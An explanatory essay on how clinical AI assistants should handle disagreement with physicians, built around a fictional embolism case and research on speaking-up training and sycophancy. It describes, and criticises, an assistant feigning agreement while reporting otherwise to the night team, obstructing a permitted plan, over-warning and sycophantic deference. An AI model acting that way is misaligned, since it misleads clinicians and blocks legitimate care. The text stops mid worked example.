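# How Clinical AI Assistants Should Hold, Soften or Escalate Disagreement with Physicians

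## What it means for an AI to disagree with a physician

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. Researchers began building it in the 1970s, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, and hospitals now run it inside electronic health records and order-entry systems. A physician can nearly always override the software, either by acting against its recommendation or by dismissing it. Software that only issues drug warnings usually does nothing more after an override. A language model can reply to the physician, revise its conclusion and keep handling the same patient's record for days, so someone has to decide what it should do after a physician rejects its advice.

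### A small clot in a patient who has bled before

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old who comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A CT scan of the lung arteries shows a small, subsegmental pulmonary embolism. An AI system called PE-TER recommends full-dose anticoagulation. Dr. Parker, an experienced physician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

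PE-TER is a fictional AI that chooses the treatment once a physician has diagnosed an embolism. Pozzi and colleagues, who are ethicists, invented it because they knew of no real AI that does this. They drafted the case with help from clinical experts and stipulated that PE-TER's recommendations are about as good as those of human clinicians and that it has been in routine use for over five years. These stipulations rule out the easy answer that Dr. Parker should ignore PE-TER because it is new or performs poorly.

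A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that has travelled to an artery of the lung, usually from a deep vein in the leg or pelvis. A subsegmental embolism is lodged in one of the small outer branches. Untreated embolism can kill. Pozzi and colleagues put the mortality at up to 30%, though that figure is for acute embolism in general, not for small clots like this one. Anticoagulants ("blood thinners" such as heparin or apixaban) stop new clots from forming but do not dissolve the existing one, and they raise the risk of bleeding. Creager, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in the embolism guideline that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology issued with eight other societies, call anticoagulation the mainstay of therapy for a confirmed embolism. They also note that chronic kidney disease raises the risk of both clots and bleeding, so this patient's kidney disease is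 a reason both for and against anticoagulation.

Two good physicians could easily disagree about this patient, because Dr. Parker's plan and PE-TER's advice both have some support. Dr. Parker's plan has support in *Personalized anticoagulant therapy in venous thromboembolism*, which says structured monitoring can be an acceptable alternative for selected low-risk patients who have a high risk of bleeding and no clot in the large leg veins. Craciun, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome*, find monitoring defensible only for a single subsegmental defect that an expert has confirmed, with clear ultrasound scans of both legs, enough heart and lung reserve, no active cancer or other lasting risk factor, and assured follow-up. Those stricter conditions support PE-TER's advice, because the case, as Pozzi and colleagues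 describe it, includes no leg ultrasound and no expert review of the scan. The American College of Chest Physicians guidelines, as Rouleau, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) summarise them, also do not suggest monitoring for patients with marked symptoms, which might or might not describe someone with sudden breathlessness and a racing pulse. SAFE-SSPE, a randomised trial of the two policies, began in 2020 and was still listed as recruiting in May 2026 in DataLookout's copy of its registry record, *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients With Isolated Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*.

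Pozzi and colleagues use "disagreement" to mean only that the system's output diverges from the course the clinician prefers, without supposing that the system is an agent with beliefs. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) first excludes conflicts that come from plain error. Dr. Parker may have overlooked last week's kidney results, for example, or the AI system PE-TER may have malfunctioned and misread the scan. In either case, the remedy is to go with whichever side is free of the error. The remaining conflicts are true disagreements, in which both sides have sound grounds for incompatible conclusions or both are wrong. Because nobody at the bedside knows in advance which kind of conflict it is, Kempt and colleagues hold that a physician can meaningfully disagree with a machine only if she can follow how it reached its suggestion.

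### What an override looks like

Most clinical decision support still consists of fixed rules of the kind that *Designing Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS)* describes as "if-then-else". For example, a warning appears when a physician orders a certain drug for a patient whose kidney function is below a set value. The physician can override it with a click, sometimes after picking a reason from a list, and the rule stays the same. In the embolism case, such an alert would probably favor Dr. Parker's decision to prescribe nothing. A typical drug rule is triggered by an order, so a prescription for full-dose anticoagulation could set off a warning about bleeding or kidney function, while her decision would set off none. Some newer alerts adapt, and according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, they can take earlier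 overrides into account when determining whether to warn again, so an override can affect later patients. This is an improvement if physicians dismissed the earlier warnings because they were useless, but if they did so because they were busy, the system may suppress useful warnings.

The Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index (PESI) is a risk score that gives one point for each year of age, so this patient starts at 75, and a pulse of 110 or more would add 20. In the new American categories, as Craciun and colleagues set them out, a score of up to 85 counts as low severity. Creager and colleagues recommend a hospital stay for patients with symptoms and an elevated score, and generally an early discharge for those with a low one. Dr. Parker would be overriding the score if she rejected that recommendation and sent home a patient with symptoms and an elevated score. But PESI has no item for past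 bleeding, which is her main worry here, so she could fully accept the score and still withhold the drug.

Language models are used in two arrangements. In one, the model reads the record in the background while the physician works, and posts a comment when something seems wrong. It can pick up things nobody wrote a rule for, such as a scan report that mentions an embolism with no treatment order after it, or a nurse's note from the spring that records a swollen calf. The physician didn't ask for the comment, and if she overrides it, she usually does so without replying. She closes it, or never opens it, and signs her plan. The software may then be unable to distinguish a comment she considered and rejected from one that nobody read.

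In the other arrangement, the physician talks to the model. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* contrasts this interactivity with rule-based alerts. Dr. Parker can type that the patient is stable and frightened of another bleed, and ask whether full-dose treatment still makes sense. Her override may be an argument, new information, or a bare instruction to drop the subject, and these deserve different responses. This is also the only one of these forms in which a physician can talk the software out of a correct conclusion, even just by repeating herself.

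### Assessment, statement and action

Suppose Dr. Parker has heard PE-TER's advice and enters her own plan: no anticoagulant, regular checks of pulse and oxygen, and a review in the morning. Suppose also that PE-TER is a chat assistant with access to the record. What it concludes, what it says and what it does are now separate questions.

The AI's assessment is its conclusion about the patient, in this case that full-dose anticoagulation offers the better prospects. It can keep or revise that conclusion. Its statement is what it tells Dr. Parker or writes in the record. It can state its view once or repeat it, more or less forcefully. Its action is what it does about the order. It can file the plan and schedule the checks, or it can obstruct the plan by refusing to file it, delaying the paperwork, or demanding a second signature first.

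An assistant can disagree with a physician in its assessment, in what it says or in what it does, and these don't always occur together. A hard stop, which blocks an order until someone meets a condition or another person agrees, obstructs the physician based only on a rule. An assistant may keep its assessment and say no more about it. It may also tell Dr. Parker that she is right and then describe the patient as undertreated in the summary it prepares for the night shift. This is about the worst combination, because she doesn't know there is still anything to discuss.

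The assistant's task in the embolism case is fairly modest. It could write, "The monitoring plan is filed. On present findings I still favour anticoagulation, mainly because there is no leg ultrasound." It should then carry out the plan as well as it can, including the checks that would show early if the plan is failing. The physician still decides. Kempt and colleagues argue that she should remain the sole decision-maker because only she can bear responsibility, and they grant her a "prerogative to be wrong". That argument is about who decides, and it gives the assistant no reason to report a conclusion other than the one it has reached. They also hold that a physician who rejects a reasonable suggestion from the machine owes a reason for doing so. That duty would seem to mean little if the assistant withdrew its suggestion as soon as she objected.

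Pretended agreement also does practical harm. Dr. Parker may count it as a second opinion in her favour. The colleague who takes over at night will read that the physician and the AI agree, and if the patient's oxygen level then drops, that colleague will have lost a clue to the most likely cause. Obstructing Dr. Parker would be wrong too, because monitoring is within the range of what careful physicians do and a delay helps nobody. That reasoning would not apply to an order for ten times the intended dose.

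Some of the vocabulary for this problem comes from hospitals, where staff have long faced a version of it. Voice, or speaking up, means raising a concern, question or correction with someone who has the power to act on it. Whether a nurse or junior doctor does so depends in part on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that no one will be punished for raising concerns or admitting mistakes. Hospitals also teach staff set steps for challenging a senior colleague. An assistant has no career to lose, but training can still make it defer much as a frightened junior doctor would. This tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right is called sycophancy. PE-TER would be sycophantic if it switched to monitoring after Dr. Parker typed only that she disagreed.

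Humans have a corresponding weakness called automation bias, which is accepting a machine's advice when their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject it. This is why an assistant cannot simply press harder whenever it is confident. If PE-TER repeats its advice until Dr. Parker gives in, and the patient then bleeds, the assistant has removed the safeguard that her override provided.

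### Fact, prediction and value

Dr. Parker and PE-TER could disagree about quite different things, and how strong the case is for considering the AI's view depends on what they disagree about.

They might disagree about a fact, such as whether there is a clot at all, which can be unsettled with subsegmental findings. Craciun and colleagues warn that small defects on the scan are prone to artefact, and *Padua Score and D-dimer for Pulmonary Embolism Exclusion in the Elderly* reports that readers of such scans differ substantially. The registry summary of the SAFE-SSPE trial, in TrialX's *Clinical surveillance vs anticoagulation*, leaves open whether the finding is a true embolism, a milder form of the disease, part of the lung's normal clearing of small clots, or a false positive. Still, the question has an answer, and a second radiologist or an ultrasound of the legs can help them get closer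 to it. The AI's claim is strongest here because Dr. Parker's seniority has no bearing on whether there is a clot. If the AI reads the scan as a clot, it should continue to do so until somebody produces evidence against it. By the same standard, it should give way quickly on facts it has no access to, since Dr. Parker can examine the patient, while PE-TER, as Pozzi and colleagues imagine it, may be working mainly from the scan.

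They might instead agree on the clot but disagree about whether this patient will bleed on full-dose treatment, or have another clot without it. They can't look up the answer, so the AI's claim depends on its record and on whether its data included patients like this one. The most important part of that record is calibration, which means that among patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk of bleeding, about one in ten does bleed. Creager and colleagues point out that the large trials of the newer oral anticoagulants in embolism excluded people with severe kidney disease (stages 4 and 5). If this patient's disease is that advanced, PE-TER and Dr. Parker are both extrapolating. The outcome won't settle the disagreement either, because a patient can do well on monitoring alone even if the AI was right that one in twenty such patients would have another clot.

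Finally, Dr. Parker and the AI might agree on the clot and on both risks but recommend different treatments, because one considers a new clot the worse outcome and the other a major bleed. Pozzi and colleagues observe that both recommendations can be risk-averse, each aiming to avoid a different harm. This is a disagreement about values, and the patient's values are the ones that count. In their example, the patient has had bad experiences and has told Dr. Parker about a fear of bleeding on anticoagulants. The AI has the weakest claim here. It may ask whether the patient has heard about both risks, but it has no standing to choose between them on the patient's behalf. Dr. Parker's authority on this point also comes from the patient. If her own fear of bleeding drives the plan, rather than the patient's, it deserves no more deference than the weighting PE-TER's designers built into the software.

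Real disputes tend to mix all of these. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, remark that medical decisions "are rarely about facts alone", and "give full-dose anticoagulation" combines a reading of the scan, two forecasts and a view about which harm is worse. An assistant does better to state these separately. It can say that it reads the scan as a clot, give its estimates for bleeding and recurrence, and add that its recommendation assumes a patient who would mind another clot more than a bleed. If Dr. Parker replies that this patient feels the opposite, PE-TER can sincerely change its recommendation to monitoring and leave both estimates unchanged. Lowering its estimate of the clot risk to suit her plan would be sycophancy, and it would distort the numbers the patient needs in order to choose.

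## How clinicians are taught to challenge a senior colleague

Hospital staff who think a senior physician is making a mistake often say nothing, even when the mistake could kill the patient. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* (Schwappach and Gehring, 2014) describes a simulation study in which an attending physician deliberately created dangerous situations, including fatal drug doses. The nurses and residents challenged only a few of these situations. Hospitals now teach staff scripts for speaking up. Whether designers of clinical AI assistants should copy these scripts depends partly on why people stay silent, because a script that helps a frightened person may do little for software.

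### Why staff stay silent

Schwappach and Gehring interviewed 32 doctors and nurses from seven Swiss oncology units about times when they had noticed something unsafe and had to decide whether to mention it. Most felt fairly comfortable raising concerns, especially about drugs, and nearly all who did so wanted to protect a particular patient. They also gave many reasons for keeping quiet.

Hierarchy troubled almost everyone, usually through a vague sense that they should not correct a superior. Residents expected their direct supervisor to raise concerns with the head of department, and found it nearly impossible to do so themselves if the supervisor said nothing. A third feared consequences such as an angry reaction or a damaged working relationship. Thirteen had particular colleagues they would not confront. Some had given up because they had spoken up before and nothing had changed.

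Twenty of the 32 called the presence of other people the main barrier to speaking up, because they did not want to humiliate a colleague. More than a third worried that a patient who overheard would lose trust in the doctor. Schwappach and Gehring imagine a nurse who sees a senior doctor skip hand disinfection at the bedside and says nothing, judging the loss of trust to be worse than the risk of infection.

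Staff also doubted their own reading of an event because the other person had far more experience. This is a better reason for silence than fear, since the senior colleague is often right, and some of the silence is therefore good judgement. But experience seems to reduce this doubt faster than it reduces the reluctance to speak up. Toy, Daly Guris and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up*, gave a questionnaire to 81 anaesthesiologists and trainees at an American hospital. On a five-point scale, confidence in spotting and explaining a problem averaged 3.63 among trainees in their second postgraduate year and 4.30 among those in their fourth. Assertiveness stayed around 2.6 in every trainee year, and only the attending physicians scored higher, at 3.62.

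Nurses also stay silent for more mundane reasons. *Assertiveness in Nursing* (Al-hawaiti, Sharif and Elsayes, 2025), a review of 15 studies, found that some nurses feared seeming impolite, particularly in Japan, where group harmony is highly valued. It also mentions a nurse who watched a resident ignore infection-control rules and did not intervene because she was busy with her own work.

### The wards that reported more errors

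In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors than badly led ones. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators reviewed the charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have, and the rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

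The units with better leaders had more errors. The correlation between the error rate and the staff's rating of their nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The relation grew slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for severity of illness to check whether the better-led units simply had sicker patients.

She proposed that staff in the better units were more willing to admit their mistakes. The most persuasive support comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 with errors that also showed up in the charts, which could easily be chance in eight units. If the well-led units had been more careless, the charts should have shown it too. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor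 the survey results, observed the units and ranked them for openness. This ranking closely followed the error rates, with one unit out of place.

Nurses in different units of the same hospital described very different working environments. One said that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while another said, "You get put on trial!" According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

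Edmondson studied only eight units, and her direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55, which was not statistically significant. She also could not show that open units made fewer errors, because nobody can count undetected errors. She did show that the number of errors recorded depends on how willing staff are to report them as well as on the quality of care.

Edmondson developed the idea three years later in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), which introduced the concept of team psychological safety. She distinguished it from closeness, since members of a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree. She tested it on 51 teams in a manufacturing company, so her results are not evidence about hospitals. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing errors, and teams that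 showed more of this behaviour performed better. Once she accounted for safety, a team's confidence in its own ability was not associated with learning behaviour.

Evaluators who judge a clinical assistant by how often it disagrees with physicians will face the same problem Edmondson did. If an assistant raises few objections on a ward, the physicians there may be excellent, or the assistant may be failing to raise objections it should. Independent reviewers would have to read the charts to find out which.

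### The scripts

Hospitals adapted much of this training from crew resource management, a form of teamwork training that airlines developed to reduce accidents caused by human error. Most of the resulting scripts use graded assertiveness, in which a clinician raises a concern in steps, becoming more forceful only if the previous step fails.

Chan, So and colleagues (2016), in *Does classroom-based crew resource management training have an effect on attitudes*, describe a five-step model in which the speaker gets the other person's attention, expresses concern, states the problem, proposes an action and reaches a decision. If a consultant is ordering penicillin for a patient whose chart lists a penicillin allergy, a nurse might say, "Dr. Lee, could you wait before signing that? I'm worried about the antibiotic. The chart lists a penicillin allergy. Could we use something else? Shall I ask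 the pharmacy for an alternative?"

SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation, puts information in a fixed order, typically for a phone call or a handover. The nurse would say that the patient is due a first dose of penicillin (situation), that the chart records an allergy from 2019 (background), that the dose could cause a serious reaction (assessment), and that the doctor should choose another drug (recommendation). SBAR is a good format for reporting, but it has no step for what to do when the doctor says no.

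In advocacy-inquiry, the speaker states what they have seen and what they think, then asks a real question about the other person's reasoning. A nurse might say to a consultant, "The chart lists a penicillin allergy, so I would avoid this drug. How are you thinking about it?" The question matters because the consultant may know something the nurse doesn't, for instance that a specialist has since tested the patient and ruled the allergy out. Stating the concern matters too, because a distracted consultant might just say yes to "Is penicillin all right?"

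The two-challenge rule covers what to do when a colleague ignores a concern. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a training scenario for anaesthesia residents, sets out the sequence recommended by TeamSTEPPS, an American teamwork programme for healthcare. The speaker firmly and respectfully states the concern, the problem and a solution. If there is no response, the speaker repeats this and makes sure the other person acknowledges hearing it. If the matter is still unresolved, the speaker uses stronger language or goes to a supervisor.

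Challenges can be blunt in practice. In *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care*, a study from Bihar, India, a mentor recalls nurses using the rule with doctors who were treating dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. "We can't [only] give Lasix because we are not preventing the convulsions," they said, referring to a diuretic, and then named the drug the patient needed for her blood pressure. The sentence works because it identifies a gap in the treatment that a doctor can check at once.

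CUS and PACE supply the stronger language. CUS takes its name from "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety", and some versions add a final "stop". PACE stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency action. In the penicillin case they might sound like this:

| Script | Step | What the nurse might say or do |
|---|---|---|
| CUS | Concerned | "I am concerned about the penicillin allergy." |
| CUS | Uncomfortable | "I am uncomfortable giving this dose." |
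| CUS | Safety | "This is a safety issue. We need to stop." |
| PACE | Probe | "Did you know the chart lists a penicillin allergy?" |
| PACE | Alert | "I think this drug could cause a serious reaction." |
| PACE | Challenge | "Please hold the dose until we have checked the allergy." |
| PACE | Emergency action | Withholds the dose and calls for help. |

The next step after the scripts is the chain of command, in which the nurse takes the problem to a charge nurse, then to a supervisor or a more senior physician. An AI's concern also needs a recipient, and choosing one is a separate problem.

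Clinicians can find it hard to challenge a colleague even when that colleague isn't senior to them. *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic* describes an exercise for newly qualified British doctors in which an auxiliary nurse without protective equipment pushed a tea trolley into the room of a patient with suspected Covid. Many of the doctors found it difficult to challenge her.

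### The two-challenge rule in the embolism case

Dr. Parker has just entered her plan to monitor the 75-year-old with the small clot and give no anticoagulant. If PE-TER followed the two-challenge rule and phrased its first challenge as advocacy-inquiry, it might write, "I would favour full-dose anticoagulation. The record has no leg ultrasound, so the patient may have a larger clot in the leg that monitoring would leave untreated. Could we order an ultrasound today? Is the earlier bleed your main reason for withholding anticoagulation?"

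If the physician files the plan without answering, PE-TER can't tell whether she read the message and dismissed it or was busy with another patient, so a second challenge is legitimate. It should be short: "Before this goes to the night team, can you confirm that you want to monitor without a leg ultrasound?"

Dr. Parker replies that the bleed was serious, that the patient is afraid of another, and that she will order the ultrasound in the morning. They still disagree, but the rule has served its purpose because she has heard the concern and answered it. PE-TER should not escalate to "This is a safety issue". Monitoring is a defensible plan, so that would exaggerate the risk, and Dr. Parker would be right to trust the next such message less. A tenfold overdose of heparin would be a safety issue from the start, and a good nurse would skip the gentler steps.

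The scripts cover how to escalate a concern but offer little help in judging whether it is serious enough to escalate. That judgment is left to the speaker. This is usually safe with nurses, because they have to overcome so much reluctance to speak at all that they are unlikely to do so over something minor.

### Whether the training works

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) ran an early test of the two-challenge rule in a simulation study of anaesthesia residents. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, report that the residents attended a workshop on speaking up and faced scenarios with openings to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthesiologist. Their speaking up improved, but Pian-Smith and colleagues had expected much higher scores because they had told the residents about these openings in advance.

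The later *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) randomised practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions to a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulated operation. The 35 who had already taken the workshop did not perform significantly better than the 36 who had not in any of three events that called for a challenge. O'Donovan and McAuliffe add that only a quarter of the participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthesiologist. With 71 people the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and established specialists may be harder to change than trainees, but the result is discouraging and this is the better designed of the two studies.

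The debriefings suggest a reason. Participants most often mentioned uncertainty about the issue itself as a hurdle, and a workshop on phrasing can do little about that. They said that having a script helped, but so did getting a second opinion.

Other trials have had better results. In a randomised trial that O'Donovan and McAuliffe include, Thomas and colleagues taught teamwork as part of a course on resuscitating newborns. In a simulated resuscitation, the trained group asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often than the control group. The training covered a range of team behaviours, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of any one script.

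Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. Chan and colleagues surveyed 164 hospital staff in Hong Kong before and after a single training session. Agreement with the statement "I will speak up, regardless of who might be affected" rose from 3.66 to 4.07 out of 5. There was no control group, and people tend to agree that speaking up is important when they have just been taught that it is. O'Connor and colleagues, whose study O'Donovan and McAuliffe also review, showed interns videos of senior physicians recalling times they had struggled to be assertive. Trained interns had better attitudes towards speaking up to seniors, but their behaviour in exercises with actors playing patients did not improve significantly.

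O'Donovan and McAuliffe found 14 interventions. Going by their descriptions, four were evaluated by scoring how staff spoke up or communicated in simulated cases, and two by counting events or complaints. Most of the others were evaluated with questionnaires, interviews or observation of meetings, and one had no formal evaluation. An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found a similar mix, with two studies in which behaviour improved and three in which more participants merely felt able to speak.

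The two interventions evaluated with counts show how hard it is to measure the effect on patients. Johnson and Kimsey reported that near misses and serious adverse events requiring investigation fell markedly after training, and Shapiro and colleagues reported that concerns about unprofessional behaviour rose over three years. Both results count as successes, but Edmondson's study gives a reason for caution, because near misses can also fall when people stop reporting them, and concerns can also rise when behaviour gets worse.

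Reviews have found little evidence that psychological safety affects patient safety. In *Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) looked for studies that linked psychological safety to objective measures of patient safety, excluding those in which staff rated how safe they thought their patients were. They read 89 papers in full and accepted nine, eight of them American. The outcomes differed too much to combine, and the reviewers often disagreed about which papers qualified. They call the evidence equivocal. *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting* reviews 62 papers from 19 countries, but only ten of them conclude that low psychological safety harms patients, and they do so by inference.

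Plenty of evidence shows that training improves attitudes, and some shows that it changes behaviour in simulations, but hardly any shows that patients do better. A benefit to patients remains plausible, because a correct objection can prevent harm only if somebody makes it. In *Speaking Up Is Related to Better Team Performance in Simulated Anesthesia Inductions*, Kolbe, Burtscher and colleagues (2012) found that teams that spoke up more tended to perform better, although being a good team may also make members more likely to speak up.

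### The person on the receiving end

Most of this training treats silence as a fault in the junior person. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* argues that research pays too little attention to what team leaders do to cause it. In the study's simulations, an obstetrician secretly working with the researchers made a deliberate error of judgement or behaved unprofessionally at five scripted moments. The rest of the team, 39 people over 13 runs, had to decide whether to object. Twelve of the faculty were then interviewed about how they affect whether people speak up, and the title suggests they were self-critical.

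Timing and tone affect how people take criticism. In a doctoral dissertation that O'Donovan and McAuliffe review, Dufresne studied debriefings after a simulated anaesthesia emergency. Teams felt less safe when the leader made negative judgements, and also when the leader mixed advocacy with inquiry in the first ten minutes. Some people regard that technique as a gentle way to disagree. The finding may not apply to challenges over a live order, but it suggests that even well-worded criticism can come too early.

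Rank doesn't fully predict who will take offence. A resident in Schwappach and Gehring's interviews described a colleague who would be "touchy for days" after a correction. A senior doctor said that nurses disliked hearing about their lapses from doctors, and concluded that doctors should keep quiet about them.

An assistant has no working relationship to damage, but its corrections can still hurt a physician's pride and weaken her patient's trust in her. If PE-TER's objection appears on a screen that the patient can read, Dr. Parker is in much the same position as a doctor whom a nurse contradicts at the bedside. The staff in the Swiss interviews would have waited until they were in the corridor. An assistant can do the equivalent by sending the message only to the physician, unless the order is about to do harm.

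### What carries over to an assistant

A language model risks no reprisal for contradicting a consultant and doesn't get tired towards the end of a night shift. That makes it attractive as a safeguard in the situation Schwappach and Gehring describe, where an attending orders a fatal dose and a room full of people lets it happen. A model's sycophancy can look like timidity, but training designed to help frightened nurses speak up is unlikely to correct it.

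Objecting too often is likely to be a more common problem for AI assistants than objecting too rarely. A nurse with a dozen small worries has to choose which one is worth a phone call at night. Many of the Swiss interviewees wondered whether the risk to the patient "justifies" speaking up. Choosing this way is crude and sometimes suppresses a warning that would have saved someone, but it also spares physicians many doubtful warnings. An assistant has no similar need to choose, because it can easily comment on every order in the hospital. Physicians who receive such comments all day may stop reading them, as they have with drug alerts. The assistant's developers therefore have to decide which concerns it should raise.

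The same difference weakens the case for persistence. When a junior doctor raises a point a second time, a sensible senior takes it more seriously, partly because the junior has risked looking foolish, which few people do over a trifle. PE-TER risks nothing by repeating itself, so Dr. Parker can't judge the strength of its case from the repetition. "I am uncomfortable" has a similar problem. The phrase has force when a nurse says it because it is an admission that nurses don't make lightly. PE-TER would be using words that somebody chose because they are effective. Giving Dr. Parker an estimate of the risk and the reason for it would be more honest and more useful.

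Accountability also restrains human challengers. A nurse who stops a procedure has to answer for the delay, and her colleagues will remember a false alarm. PE-TER has no professional licence at risk. The company that sells it may have an incentive to make it warn too often, because a missed warning can lead to a lawsuit, while many needless ones only waste other people's time.

The lower steps of the scripts transfer better to an AI assistant than the upper ones. An assistant can state the problem and its reason, propose something the physician could do about it, ask what she knows that might change the picture, and check that she has heard. Her continued disagreement isn't enough reason to escalate further. A nurse who escalates has already overcome fear, doubt and embarrassment. An assistant should instead have to meet a standard set in advance, based on how bad the harm would be and how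 likely. Of those human barriers, its designers should try to reproduce only doubt, by making the assistant less confident when the physician has information it lacks.

An AI could also make it easier for people to speak up. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, watched 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital treat a simulated patient in 45 teams of four. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing. Observers coded 9,850 events, and the researchers calculated which types of event tended to directly follow which others. They defined speaking up as contradicting what the team was saying or doing.

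In the better-performing half of the teams, members spoke up after looking at the ventilator's information far more often than chance would predict (z = 5.09, where values beyond ±1.96 are significant). In the other half, the association was not significant (z = 0.87). Speaking up followed a request for information from a human colleague less often than chance would predict, with z-scores of −2.06 in the better teams and −1.92 in the others, though the second falls just short of significance. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when it rests on information from a machine, because the objection is then less personal.

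The study is observational, so it can't show that consulting the ventilator caused anyone to speak up, though the idea is appealing and fits with the Boston anaesthesiologists' remark that a second opinion helped them speak. Confident clinicians may do more of both. The result for human colleagues may also reflect how conversation works more than courage, because people normally answer a colleague's question. The researchers compared the ventilator only with people. They recorded the use of ordinary devices separately but did not test whether a plain monitor would have the same association. It well might, since a worrying number on any screen gives people something to point to.

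Unlike a ventilator, a language model can also produce arguments. A nurse who is uneasy about Dr. Parker's plan could ask a model about it, get a full case for anticoagulation, and take that to Dr. Parker. If her unease was justified, the patient benefits. But if the model agreed only because she sounded worried, it would have turned a reasonable doubt into false confidence. Bienefeld and colleagues also worry that staff might "hide behind the technology" and lose the habit of voicing their own doubts. If a nurse notices that the patient looks worse than an hour ago but waits for the software to flag it, the change will go unreported.

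## When an override should change the AI's assessment

Dr. Parker is an experienced physician who has seen the patient. Physicians presumably object to bad advice more often than to good advice, so when she rejects PE-TER's advice, her objection is evidence that the advice is wrong, though rarely proof. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on any reasons or new information she gives.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, a method for measuring sycophancy in language models, also start from the idea that a rational agent treats a user's opinion as evidence, so a model that moves towards the user's view isn't necessarily being sycophantic. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be right. By this standard, a model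 would be at fault for switching to the right diagnosis because the physician sounded annoyed, but not for dropping a correct diagnosis because of a credible lab report that later proved to belong to another patient.

Making a model stubborn is not a good fix for excessive deference, because it can also make the model reject good advice. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% versus 78%), but it was also far less likely to accept the same suggestion from a source described as reliable (27% versus 98%), even when the suggestion was correct.

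### What comes with the override

Suppose Dr. Parker overrides PE-TER and adds that the patient passed black, tarry stools this morning, a sign of bleeding in the gut. PE-TER should treat this as it would treat the same finding in the chart and estimate the risks again from the beginning. The new estimates may well favour her plan. But a finding can also count against the plan of the physician who reports it. If she mentions in passing that the left calf is swollen, PE-TER should raise its estimate of the risk of clots, even though she is arguing for monitoring. If she reports what the patient wants, that can change PE-TER's recommendation but not its risk estimates.

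Physicians probably do have information of this kind. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) examines whether emergency physicians use information missing from the standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, when they decide whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) studies the same decision and reports suggestive evidence that they have such information. Physicians would have less of this advantage over a language model that reads the whole chart than over a simple score, but the model still hasn't seen the patient.

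An override may instead come with an argument. Dr. Parker might object that the big anticoagulant trials excluded patients with severe kidney disease. PE-TER should check whether this applies to her patient and whether its estimate already accounts for it. It should lower its confidence only if the point is sound and new. A bad argument can make an override less persuasive than one with no explanation. If Dr. Parker writes that small clots never matter, PE-TER learns that her objection rests on a mistake, whereas an unexplained objection might have rested on something she saw.

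A physician may override the AI without giving a clinical reason, by saying "I've been doing this for twenty years" or typing the same instruction a third time. The AI should still give her experience some weight, because experience can produce sound judgements that a physician struggles to put into words. That weight should depend on how accurate similar physicians have been on similar questions. The AI should count her experience only once, and should not change its assessment further because she cites her title or repeats herself.

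Atwell and colleagues test whether a model gives the user's opinion too much weight. They ask it for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an unnamed third party's opinion, then with the same opinion presented as the user's own. If the model moves further towards the opinion when it is the user's, they count the difference as sycophancy. Their test questions concern how conversations will end and what is moral or culturally acceptable. A clinical version would need to account for a physician who has examined the patient being a better source than an unnamed stranger, which makes some extra movement towards her reasonable. A fair comparison would describe the same attending physician twice, once as the user and once as a colleague whose view the user is passing on.

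### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI is 80% sure of its assessment and is well calibrated, so it is right in 80 of every 100 such cases. Physicians disagree with it in 20% of the cases where it is right and 70% of the cases where it is wrong. If a physician disagrees without giving a reason, how sure should the AI now be?

Physicians override the AI in 16 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. The AI is therefore right in 16 of the 30 overrides, or 53%.

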